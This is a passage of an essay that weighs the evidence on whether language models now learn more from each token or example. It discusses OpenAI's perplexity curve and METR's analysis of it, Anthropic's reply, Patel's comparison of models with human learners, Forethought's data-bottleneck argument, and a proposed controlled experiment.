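loss = E + A/(g^t · N)^α + B/(h^t · D)^β

where t is the number of years since a starting date. If h is 1.5, a token in one year is worth 1.5 tokens from the year before. The author of the Epoch AI review reports that a decomposition of this kind, done with colleagues, put most of the progress in the data term. He calls it weak evidence, since small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of it to the parameters. Even a reliable value of h wouldn't settle the argument with Patel, because it rises in the same way whether the text gets better or the model learns more from the same text.

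### OpenAI's loss curve

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which the models had not trained on. Log-perplexity is the average log loss per token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that OpenAI's newest base model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

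This is strong evidence that pretraining has recently produced much better models, but weak evidence about sample efficiency. The horizontal axis shows dates, so more text, more parameters, a larger share of code in the training data or a better algorithm could each have caused the fall. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training computation. Measuring data efficiency would require plotting them against the number of training tokens, for models trained on the same text.

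The timing also has a fairly mundane explanation. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, the steep part of the curve reflects OpenAI catching up. gw treats this as the default explanation without claiming to have proved it, and it fits the dates well.

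Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-5.2 was a far better model, so OpenAI must have made most of that progress after pretraining. He also mentions doubts about the measurement, because the sample of code is small and the published figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If they don't, the losses on part of the early curve aren't comparable.

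Anthropic responded with its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also shows loss falling over time, and stresses that the curve leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates the size of this omission for open models. Among reasoning models whose base versions had the same perplexity, scores on a general index of ability still rose 52% as fast as for the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. So perhaps half of recent progress wouldn't show up on a loss curve. That half isn't evidence of better sample efficiency either, since later training uses large amounts of additional data.

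### Learning something new after pretraining

The strongest reply to Patel's comparison with people is that he counts the wrong examples. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this as fine-tuning after roughly two decades of pretraining. On that view, the teenager should be compared with a pretrained model that learns one more task. In the discussion of the essay, a critic accepted the point about driving but said he had been making a different one, that current systems fall short of general intelligence. The essayist agreed with that too.

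Patel says a self-driving car has needed at least a thousand times more data than a teenager, even counting the teenager's sixteen years of earlier experience. He also asks why teaching one additional skill to a model that has finished pretraining still takes so much work. By his account, hundreds of experts write sample solutions and marking schemes for each skill, and the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning.

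This is a better argument than the raw token counts, because it concerns the number of examples needed for a new task. But the amount of data companies buy doesn't show how quickly a model learns from it. Even if a new model reaches last year's level with a tenth as many examples, companies may still buy thousands because the last few points of reliability are worth a lot of money. If each example became twice as useful, they might well buy more. Patel gives no case in which an older and a newer model learned the same skill from the same examples.

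The results for GPT-5 on invented arithmetic and for Qwen3 after fine-tuning come closer to answering this question, and they favour the newer models. Patel can accept these results because his claim is about how models learn during training. A model might learn rules from its prompt more efficiently just because it trained on a wider range of problems. His opponents can answer that the source of the ability doesn't matter to a user who has 50 examples.

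Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts much of Patel's description of current models. It predicts that AI will need more data than people do to learn a new skill, even once AI systems match human researchers overall. It disagrees with Patel about the future, arguing that such systems could discover a more efficient learning algorithm, and that learning algorithms carry over to new fields much better than trained models do. For example, the algorithm behind DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go, although a model trained on chess plays Go badly.

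The essay also defines software progress as reaching the same capabilities with less computation and less data, and concludes that progress can continue without more data. The historical estimates don't show that developers needed less data, because they measure computation, which developers can save by using more or better data. Forethought acknowledges that a large share of past gains may have come from data quality, which it expects to become harder to improve once the data is as good as the best human experts can make it.

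One of its examples suggests a good test. Current models understand the transformer well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it, whereas a new technique has only a paper or two. A developer could give successive models the same short description of a new technique, plus a few worked examples, and measure how well each model uses it. Performance would depend much less on how much the models had already read about the subject than it would in a test on transformers.

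The developer should pick the examples, because choosing which evidence to collect is a different skill from learning from evidence already chosen. A model could become much better at picking experiments by knowing more about past research, without getting better at learning from 50 fixed labels. A model that can identify which cases are worth labelling may still reduce the number of labels people need.

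OpenAI or Anthropic could answer the main question with a larger version of Patel and Han's experiment. They would train four models of equal size, using a 2023 recipe and a 2026 recipe on text from each year, and record the loss against the number of tokens. They would then fine-tune all four on the same new tasks, with training sets from ten examples to several thousand. If the 2026 recipe needed fewer tokens or fewer labels than the 2023 recipe on the same text, the training method would explain the gain. If only the newer text made a difference, the gain would come from the data, as Patel argues.
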